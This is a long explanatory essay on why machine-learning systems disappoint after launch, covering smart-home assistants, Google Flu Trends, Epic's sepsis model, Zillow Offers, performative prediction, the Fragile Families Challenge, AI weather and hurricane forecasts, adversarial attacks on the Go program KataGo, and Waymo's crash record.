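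Other failures were real misunderstandings. The largest group, about 43%, came from overlooking information in the prompt, such as the current volume of a speaker or the absence of an air purifier. To help, Li and colleagues gave a model only the rooms that a search program selected as relevant. For about three-quarters of single-device commands, the search returned nothing useful about the device's state. The model then did worse on valid commands and better on invalid ones, presumably because so many devices seemed not to exist. An owner would have blamed the model for refusing a valid command, although the search program had left out the device.

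Li and colleagues got better results by training a small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on HomeBench's training commands. The trained model did better on every kind of command than GPT-4o did with examples. It succeeded on more than 80% of commands of most kinds, but on fewer than 70% of valid or mixed commands for several devices. Its performance also held up on two devices that were absent from training. However, GPT-3.5, an older language model, wrote all the training and test commands, so the scores don't show how the trained model would cope with people who interrupt themselves, mumble or forget what a device is called.

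### Twenty commands a day

A success rate that looks good in a review can be irritating to live with. Suppose an assistant carries out 98% of simple commands correctly, and a household gives it 20 a day:

failures per day = 20 × 0.02 = 0.4

An assistant that receives 20 commands a day and carries out 98% of them correctly would fail on average once every two and a half days, or 146 times a year. If failures are independent, the chance of a day without any is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. To fail only once a month, the assistant would need a success rate of about 99.8%.

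Routines are less dependable than single commands because every step has to work. If a bedtime routine has ten steps and the assistant gets each one right 98% of the time, the whole routine succeeds about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). The household would find a light on or a door unlocked on about 18 nights in 100. For the routine to work 99 nights in 100, each step would have to succeed 99.9% of the time.

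The same arithmetic accounts for the low scores on HomeBench's mixed commands, which required 6.2 operations on average. GPT-4o with examples had an F1 score of 79% on them. If we treat that as the chance of getting each operation right, the chance of getting them all right is 0.79⁶·², or 23%, which matches the model's score. For o3-mini the calculation gives 38%, which also matches. A model that gets about four in five operations right will therefore get most long commands wrong, even if no single operation is especially hard.

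Real failures cluster around particular faults. The fault with coloured lights affected every attempt until Google fixed it, and other faults affect only one phrase or one device. This can help the owner, because people can learn to avoid a failure that happens every time. For example, a household might use the same 20 phrases each day with a template assistant that rejects four of them, so it succeeds only 80% of the time on the first day. The occupants reword the four phrases, and from then on everything works. An assistant that fails at random on 2% of commands has its fourth failure after about ten days and keeps failing at the same rate. Most people would probably call the template assistant more dependable, despite its lower score on the first day.

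A single success rate also counts all failures equally, as an error count would have done for the smoke alarm. If an assistant replies "I don't know how to help with that", its owner loses a few seconds. Turning up the heating by mistake may be worse, and falsely reporting that the door is locked could be far more serious.

### Requests the older assistants could not handle

The older assistants were reliable partly because people could ask them for only a narrow range of things. Jain describes the choice as one between a "100 percent accurate" older technology and a less accurate one that can do much more. This overstates the older technology's accuracy, since it worked well only for people who remembered the right names, and it still had to recognise their speech. But he is right that accuracy on simple commands isn't enough to decide which technology is better.

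In September 2026, Google extended Gemini so that people could combine music commands with commands for other devices in one request (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations*). Amazon has more ambitious uses in mind, such as answering who fed the dog or which restaurant everyone wanted to try (Gerut, 2025, *Amazon’s new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos*). A list of templates probably could not cover such questions. According to Riedl, companies gave up the old template-matching design because they want assistants that can chain services together as a request demands, which template matching could not do.

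Suppose one of a household's 20 daily requests is of this open-ended kind. The old assistant fails at it every day, while the new assistant has 0.4 failures a day, which is clearly better by that count. But people stop asking for something that never works. The old assistant's daily failure then disappears, though the household loses whatever it would have gained from the request, while 95% of the new assistant's failures are on lights and timers. Whether the new assistant is worth having instead depends on what people bought the assistant for. The reviewer at mobiFlip wanted a remote control he could talk to, so the new assistant was worse for him. Somebody who had never managed to program a routine in the app might reasonably prefer it.

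Routines are probably where the new design helps most, because the model only has to interpret the request once. The owner can check the resulting routine, and ordinary software can then run it every night. The porch light in The New York Times test worked this way. A mistake in the routine would also repeat every night, but the owner could find and correct it.

Companies have tried to combine reliable device control with free conversation by using more than one model. When Tuohy wrote in December 2025, a tightly constrained version of Gemini controlled Google's devices, and a freer one, Gemini Live, held conversations. Google's head of home products told her that he eventually wanted Gemini Live to run everything. Keverenge reports that in late November 2026 Google began rolling out a version of Gemini Live that lets paying subscribers set timers and control devices mid-chat. Home Assistant's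 *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) describes a different approach, in which the open-source project gives owners complete control over how and when they use AI, so they can leave the lights to fixed rules if they prefer. Google's customers will have less choice, since the company plans to retire Google Assistant on 2 August 2027.

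## Why do some predictions about people, illness and prices fail after launch?

A bad forecast can go unnoticed for months, because the outcome arrives late and somebody has to measure it. Critics of machine learning often cite four forecasting projects: Google's flu tracker, a hospital alarm for sepsis, Zillow's programme for buying houses, and a contest to predict how children's lives would turn out. The first three disappointed after launch, each for different reasons. The contest shows that some outcomes are hard to predict even when nothing has changed.

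### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating flu levels in the United States from people's searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes official figures on the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but with a delay of a week or more. Google tried to estimate that share for the current week.

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) describes the failure of Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches. Google's engineers picked 45 variables from 50 million search queries, fitted a formula to data from 2003 to 2007, and tested it on data from 2007 to 2008. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. In 2009 the tracker missed the swine flu outbreak, which didn't follow the usual winter pattern. Google expanded the formula to about 160 variables,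 but the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and at one point were more than double the CDC's figure. Google revised the formula twice more and shut the tracker down in 2015.

The original test was weaker than it looked. The engineers had only 1,152 official figures to match against 50 million queries, so many queries were bound to fit by chance. They removed some of these by hand, including searches about high school basketball, whose season, like flu's, is in winter. The test also relied on correlation, which can be high even when predictions are far off. As Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out, predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

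They compared Google's estimates with a simple rule, which was to assume that this week's share of flu visits equals the latest one the CDC has published. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google by 0.38. This comparison slightly favors the rule because it uses the CDC's final figures, which weren't available at the time. With the figures first published, where these survive, the average error was 0.27 points for the rule and 0.42 for Google.

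Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit the rule's success to its simplicity and its quick response to change. Castle's reply, *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, warns against conflating simplicity with adaptability. One of the original paper's results supports her. A rule that repeats the figure from a year earlier is just as simple, but it was off by 0.73 points, almost twice Google's error.

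Google Flu Trends' estimates stayed too high for two years, and changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause than the one Google gave. Google blamed news coverage that made healthy people search for flu, but a scare would be unlikely to last that long. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it had begun listing possible diagnoses for people who typed in symptoms such as fever. Someone who looked up flu might then click on a suggestion about flu treatments, so one patient could produce two searches. Searches about treatments, and about telling flu from a cold, closely tracked the errors in the estimates. This would be concept shift, because the same searches came to indicate less flu. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the exact causes remain unknown because Google released few details.

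The searches did contain useful information. In one test, a formula that combined Google's estimates with earlier CDC figures had an average error of 0.23 points, compared with 0.31 for a formula using CDC figures alone and 0.49 for Google's estimates alone. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) deny in *Twitter: Big Data Opportunities—Response* that the tracker's problems are inherent to work with big data. Google could have kept correcting its estimates against the CDC's weekly figures.

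### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, released a program that calculated a patient's risk of sepsis from their electronic record several times an hour. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 (the ranking score used for the chest X-ray networks, where guessing gives 0.5). Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital measured 0.63 over about 38,000 hospital stays. The alarm missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it went off for 18% of all patients.

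The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) traces the gap to what Epic had trained the model to predict. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its start to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Epic had used a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what people care about. Doctors want to know about patients whose sepsis they haven't noticed yet, and a record of when doctors acted is a poor guide to those patients.

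*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this matters by scoring the model three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
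| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any order that suggested treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks excellent when its score includes flags for patients whom doctors are already treating, but it does no better than guessing when those flags are excluded. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review that the records probably encode doctors' suspicions. For instance, an order for a blood culture strongly suggests that someone suspects an infection.

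The AUC of 0.47 may understate how well the alarm worked. Kamran and colleagues gave each patient the highest score recorded in the period that counted. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition about five hours after arrival, while the others typically stayed for 86 hours. The longer stays gave patients without sepsis more chances to get one high score by accident, which would lower the AUC. Even so, doctors probably couldn't have learned much from the alarm that they didn't already know.

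The accuracy of Epic's sepsis model also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combines three outside evaluations of the model and reports an AUC of 0.65. Epic's model for predicting unplanned readmissions held up much better, with an AUC of 0.70 in outside tests and 0.73 in Epic's own. One plausible reason is that hospitals disagree less about whether a patient has been readmitted than about whether a patient has sepsis.

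### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), it is trained on each hospital's own records and learns from a clinical definition called Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. Sepsis-3 requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ damage.

Epic's updated sepsis model performed well in the largest test so far. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems after the new model had gone live. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, at least as good as the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old model, running silently in the background on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new model's AUC was still between 0.80 and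 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

Most of its alerts are still false. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. This is largely because sepsis is rare, as leaks were in the new flats. In Michigan, 41 of every 1,000 patients in the study developed sepsis. The alarm caught about 25 of them and also went off for about 160 patients who didn't have it.

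The new definition is still a proxy. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that perfectly predicted when patients would meet it could therefore still alert doctors too late, unless it alerted them many hours ahead.

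Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new model saved lives. They report that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old model as of August 2025.

### Zillow's offers

Zillow, an American property website, started a programme called Zillow Offers, which bought houses directly from their owners to renovate and resell. To make an offer, Zillow had to forecast what a house would sell for some months later. On 2 November 2021 it announced that it was closing the programme. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

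Zillow Group (2021) did not say how accurate its forecasts were or were meant to be, so the only evidence is financial. In the third quarter, the company cut the book value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in those three months and sold 3,032. The write-down averages about $31,000 per home bought that quarter. Michigan Public describes the $304 million as the programme's loss for the quarter, but the division that ran it lost $422 million before tax. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy, and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff.

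Outsiders can't tell from this how good Zillow's forecasting model was. Home prices had risen unusually fast during the pandemic, so the past was a poor guide. Zillow also had too little capacity to renovate and resell its homes, which delayed sales, and prices are harder to forecast six months ahead than three.

Another problem would not show up in any held-out test on past sales. Suppose two houses are each worth $300,000, and the model values one at $315,000 and the other at $285,000, so its average error is zero. If Zillow offers what the model predicts, owners who know what their houses are worth will accept the high offer and refuse the low one, and Zillow will buy one house and overpay by $15,000. Any firm that buys based on forecasts faces this problem, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Zillow did not blame its losses on this, so it is unclear how much it contributed.

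### Predictions that change what they predict

A weather forecast has no effect on the weather. A forecast about people often changes what they do, and then the forecaster is trying to hit a target that moves in response to the aim. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave this a formal treatment under the name performative prediction. A prediction is performative if putting the model to use changes the distribution of the data on which people will judge it. The ordinary risk of a program is its average loss on a fixed distribution. The performative version is:

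performative risk(f) = average of loss(f(x), y), over the data that arise when f is in use

Imagine a school that predicts what share of a group of pupils will fail the year. Without help, 40% would fail. Teachers give more tutoring when the predicted share is higher, and each predicted percentage point lowers the true figure by half a point:

actual = 40% − ½ × predicted

Each year, the school retrains the model on the previous year's results.

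| Year | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 27.5% |

The predictions settle at 26.7%, where the forecast matches the outcome. Perdomo and his co-authors call such a model performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it. But the first year's forecast, which was off by 20 points, led to the fewest failures, so a head teacher who judged the model by its accuracy would have rejected the most useful version.

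A stable prediction doesn't always have the lowest error. Error here is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with a failure coded as 1 and a pass as 0. At the stable prediction of 26.7%, the error is 0.196. If the model overstates the risk and predicts 32.5%, 23.75% of students fail and the error falls to 0.189. The higher prediction leads to more tutoring, which makes the results more uniform and so easier to predict.

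Retraining works in this example because the teachers' response is moderate. If each predicted point lowered failures by one and a half points, the stable forecast would be 16%, but a school that started with a forecast of 20% would retrain to 10%, then 25%, then 2.5%, then about 36%, and the swings would keep growing. Perdomo and his co-authors proved more generally that, under certain conditions on the loss, retraining settles if the model's effect on the data is weak enough.

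Some predictions instead help cause the outcome they predict. When a lender charges more interest to borrowers its model rates as risky, they become more likely to default, and the defaults then seem to confirm the model. This is harder to detect than the school's problem because the accuracy figures look good.

The sepsis alarm could work the same way. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, a patient with failing organs and no infection could meet the definition, and the alert would count as correct. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility, but the effect was probably small. They found no significant change in the recorded sepsis rate after the new model was introduced, and all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one.

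CSET describes a related case from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A widely used model of deaths, built at the University of Washington, was repeatedly wrong. Governments kept changing their policies, which altered both how many people fell ill and how many got tested, so the outcome and the input data shifted together. Most of the models that worked predicted only five days ahead. The forecasts were performative to the extent that governments acted because of them. The rest of the shift was ordinary change in how the data were produced, much like Google's changes to its search engine.

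### The Fragile Families Challenge

The fourth case involves no launch and no change of conditions. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, invited researchers to predict six outcomes for American families when their child was 15. These were the child's school grades and "grit", whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the main carer had been laid off or had taken job training. Teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, which social scientists had collected from the child's birth to age nine. They also saw the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the rest.

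The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them with R², which compares a set of predictions with simply guessing the average every time:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) ÷ (squared errors of guessing the average)

The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. R² measures the reduction in squared error, so the typical error shrinks by a smaller percentage. An R² of 0.19 means the typical error is only 10% smaller, since √0.81 = 0.90, and an R² of 0.05 means it is less than 3% smaller.

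For comparison, the organisers built a formula with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries did only slightly better than this formula, and many did worse. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so averaging them barely helped.

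This is low predictability, not brittleness. A brittle system scores well on a test and then fails when conditions change. Here the test families came from the same study, at the same ages, and the scores were poor from the start, so nobody who read them would have expected good predictions later. An agency that used such a model anyway would be making a mistake it could have foreseen from the scores.

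Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, tried to find out why the predictions were so poor. They split the expected error into two parts:

squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is how much outcomes differ among people with identical data. No algorithm can remove it without different data. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for people with those data. A better method or more cases can reduce it.

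The researchers then interviewed 40 of the families. One boy, Charles, had predicted grades of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his actual grades were 1.75. He attended an online school, and during the term when his grades were measured he had been working in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. A girl called Bella lost her father after the last data on her had been collected, and her mother became depressed. No survey at age nine could have included either event. Other children had help that the survey had missed, such as a neighbour who got a girl ready for school each morning.

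Adding questions about neighbours and basements would reduce the irreducible error but make learning harder. Even if each of the existing 12,942 variables were yes-or-no, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible kinds of child, and the training data included known grades for only 2,121 children.

Salganik and colleagues warn against generalising from six outcomes in one study, and other data may allow better predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 and reported that they were roughly as informative about cognition and education as genetic data or expert assessments. This is encouraging for the use of richer data, though a prediction can match an expert's and still be inaccurate.

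### Deciding on the basis of predictions

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan think the problems go beyond accuracy. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, they criticise using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and then making decisions about them based on those predictions, as some courts, employers and child-protection agencies do. The cases above illustrate several of their objections: the measured target differs from the real one, the training data don't match the conditions of use, life outcomes are hard to predict, and people change their behaviour in response to the system. They also argue that technical adjustments can't fix unequal performance across social groups, and that a proper process for contesting decisions would use up much of the time and money the system was supposed to save.

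Their most important objection, I would say to a school considering such a system, is about what a prediction can tell anyone.

Suppose one pupil has a 60% chance of failing and tutoring would make no difference, while another has a 30% chance and tutoring would cut it to 10%. If a school uses risk scores to assign a tutor, it will choose the first pupil, whom tutoring won't help, even if the scores are perfectly accurate. To choose well, the school needs to estimate how much tutoring would lower each pupil's risk, which a risk score doesn't measure.

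Defenders of these systems reply that they should be compared with the people who would otherwise make the decisions. A judge who sets bail is also predicting whether the defendant will turn up for trial. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and others that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model's could reduce the number of people jailed before trial by 40%, with no more crime and smaller racial disparities. If that is even half right, rejecting the model because it is imperfect would jail many people unnecessarily. But the figure does not come from a field trial. Courts never find out what jailed defendants would have done if released, so any such estimate depends on assumptions about them. CSET adds that the bail and sentencing algorithms in use have sometimes made racial disparities worse.

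In the 2026 study, when the new sepsis model correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors' first relevant order, depending on the health system. An alarm that is wrong three times out of four can be worth having if checking a patient takes little effort and missing a case is deadly. Epic told Becker's that other organisations with different workflows had published evidence that the older model benefited patients. Even a model with a mediocre AUC can benefit patients, because the benefit depends on what staff do after an alert as well as on how often the alert is right.

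The comparison with human judgement is strongest where an institution must decide about each individual, as with bail, and weaker where it could avoid ranking people, for instance by offering tutoring to every pupil who wants it. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check first whether any achievable accuracy would be good enough for the purpose, and then whether the complex model beats both human experts and a simple formula. In their own contest, a four-variable formula that a social worker could calculate by hand came close to the best of 160 entries.

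## Does a rigorously designed task make a learned system dependable?

The flu tracker and the sepsis alarm fit the idea that learned systems do badly on loosely specified tasks. The idea also implies that they do well on tightly specified ones. Weather forecasting, Go, driverless taxis and mathematical proof are good tests of this, because each is carefully specified in some respect and learned systems have had real success at all four.

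### Weather forecasts

Weather services have traditionally made forecasts by solving equations for the motion and heating of the air on a supercomputer. A learned weather model does not use these equations. Its builders fit it to a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather at every point on a global grid:

1. They give the model the temperature, wind and pressure all over the world at one moment in the past.
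2. The model outputs the same quantities for six or twelve hours later.
3. The builders train the model to reduce its error against the reanalysis.
4. To forecast further ahead, they feed the model's output back in as its next input. A 15-day forecast in twelve-hour steps takes 30 rounds.

One snapshot every six hours from 1979 to 2015 gives about 54,000 examples, each covering the whole planet. Physics still matters because a physics-based model helped produce the reanalysis and usually supplies the starting point for each new forecast. Forecasters can also check each forecast against the actual weather when the forecast day arrives.

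Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model trained on global weather data and on records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons. For storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of both path and wind strength were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

The 2026 season was a better test, because nobody could have tuned the model to storms that had not yet formed. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, compares forecasts made up to 6 September. DeepMind's five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, and its intensity forecasts were about as good as the center's. James Franklin, who compiled the figures, used to work at the center and is a co-author of DeepMind's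 paper, but others can check the forecasts against the storms' actual tracks.

The official forecasters were also using AI. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026), an AFP report, says the center has used AI models since June 2025 and added DeepMind's to some of its blended forecasts in 2026. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October, conventional models first predicted Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore.

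Average error doesn't measure how consistent a hurricane forecast is from one run to the next. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track forecasts had the lowest error overall but jumped around between runs, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Someone deciding whether to evacuate an island needs a forecast that doesn't reverse every six hours. Lowry says the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency.

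### Storms and heat beyond the training data

The most dangerous storms are also the rarest, so a model may have few or no examples to learn from. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this scarcity in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an earlier learned weather model. They trained one version on all the data and another without any moment when a strong tropical cyclone (roughly Category 3 to 5) existed anywhere in the world. For a third version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms.

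All three versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well. On 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, the two versions trained on strong storms did fairly well, though they underestimated the storms' strength. The version trained without strong storms failed. All its forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 had the storm weakening from the start, but Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. The similar global scores hid this difference between the versions, and nothing in the failed version's output indicated a problem.

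Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean region at a time. The resulting models did much better on that region's Category 5 storms, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, although their central pressures were just as low, probably because different physical processes drive them. The model could therefore apply what it had learned to a new region, but not to a kind of storm without close equivalents in its training data.

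Studies of record-breaking weather seem to disagree about how serious this limit is. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading learned models with the European weather centre's main physics-based model. The learned models mostly did better on average, but the physics-based model did better on record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The more a record exceeded the old one, the more the learned models underestimated it.

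Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that this comparison was unfair. The learned models in it produce a single forecast and train to minimise squared error, which makes them forecast an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 38°C, and tomorrow has a 70% chance of reaching 34°C and a 30% chance of reaching 40°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is

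0.7 × 34 + 0.3 × 40 = 35.8°C

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the temperature will reach a record 40°C. A model that weights the possible temperatures by their correct odds and forecasts the average, 35.8°C, will never predict a record. A physics-based model simulates one possible course of the weather, so it would forecast 40°C about 30% of the time.

Averaging explains why the learned models predicted too few records, but not why their errors on record days were larger. In the example, on days that reach 40°C, the averaging model is off by 4.2°C. The physics-based model is exactly right 30% of the time and off by 6°C otherwise, so its typical error, √(0.7 × 36), is 5.0°C. If the two models differed only in averaging, the physics-based one should have done worse on record days. It did better, so it either had useful information about those days or tended to forecast extremes too readily.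 Zhang and colleagues tested the second possibility by selecting the days on which a model had forecast a record, and the physics-based model still did better.

Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, sets of 50 or more forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. Two Google models beat the physics-based ensemble on 2022 heat records at every forecast length. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, the better Google model. A routine statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, but it also made the ensemble predict too many records.

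The result depends partly on which data are treated as the true temperature. The physics-based ensemble was sometimes better when judged against one widely used reanalysis. The learned models again did better when judged against readings from 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the station records were still hotter than any forecast in their ensembles. The study covers one year and only temperature.

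These findings are compatible with the failure on Category 5 storms. A heat record in these studies is a record for one place, month and hour. The 2022 heatwave was unprecedented in London, but many other cities have had hotter afternoons, so a model's training data may include similar weather from elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out poor performance on events unlike anything in the training data.

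Hurricane winds are a harder case. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that a general Google weather model located storms better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared, but tended to underestimate the strongest winds. The reanalysis has the same fault, so the model may partly have learned it from there. DeepMind's hurricane model also trains on the recorded strength of past storms, which may be why its intensity forecasts are competitive. Lowry reports that the European centre's learned model was very poor at forecasting intensity until a simple correction cut its error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. Forecasters could find and fix this fault because they had measurements to compare with the output.

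### Go

Go has much more exact rules than the weather. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. A computer can check every move and score every finished game without error. It can also generate as much training data as anyone can pay for. KataGo, a free program far stronger than any human, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure search per move in "visits", and about 64 visits are enough to make recent versions superhuman.

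In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another attacker, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring. This attacker won about 96% of games against KataGo with the rule at 4,096 visits, and 72% against the original KataGo even at ten million visits.

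The attackers played Go so badly that amateurs could beat them. Human experts also learned the ring trick and used it to defeat several other superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from hand-written positions that contained such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and a stronger one, in which they trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The repaired programs beat nearly all the attacks they had trained on. The researchers then trained new attackers against them. The table includes one number from *Beyond the Board*, an online account of the same research.

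| KataGo version | Visits per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, practised on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, practised on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, practised on more positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

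The rows involve different attackers, so the rise from 27% to 56% does not mean that KataGo had become weaker. The repairs helped somewhat, since attacks became harder to train and less effective when KataGo searched more. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, which is easy to explain to a novice. In one quite different attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not legally recapture. That attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

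Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play leaves Go programs open to these attacks. A program that practises only against an equally strong copy of itself rarely meets an opponent whose bad moves exploit its weaknesses, so even unlimited practice may never include the games that would expose them. The type of neural network does not seem to be the cause, since *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a program with a different design, a vision transformer, that also lost to the original ring attack.

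Ordinary tests would not reveal such a weakness. If KataGo blundered in one of every million positions it normally meets, and made 150 moves a game, it would lose this way about once in 6,700 games. An opponent who knew how to reach one of those positions could win nearly every time. The rules of Go specify the legal moves and how the winner is decided, but they don't limit opponents to the positions KataGo normally meets.

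A July 2026 match suggests that KataGo remains well ahead of the best human at ordinary Go. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, according to a Korean newspaper report (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to a Chinese newspaper report (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*).

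In August the former world champion Ke Jie told viewers of a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by playing like a fool. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that he described making such messy moves that the program follows along and slowly loses. This supposedly works even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Ke's remark fits the earlier experiments and suggests that players don't think the weakness has been fixed, but it is not a controlled test, and Ke did not say which programs or settings people had beaten.

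### Driverless cars

Nobody can list everything that might happen on a street, so developers of driverless cars limit where and when their cars drive. They call the permitted roads, speeds, weather and times of day the operational design domain, or operating domain for short. A taxi service might accept trips only within a mapped part of a city and stop running in heavy snow. Cummings had asked developers to show that a system works in its intended domain before releasing it, and driverless taxis are probably the best evidence on how well that approach works.

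Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the taxis' crash record over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). Waymo later reported a 91% reduction over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

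Waymo produced both comparisons, but the difference is too large for modest errors in the human estimates to explain. Its 127 million miles are still too few to compare deaths. At the American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about 1.5 deaths over that distance, so one death more or fewer would change the conclusion. The comparisons also cover the whole service, including its choice of streets and the staff who advise the cars remotely, so they do not show how the driving software would perform elsewhere.

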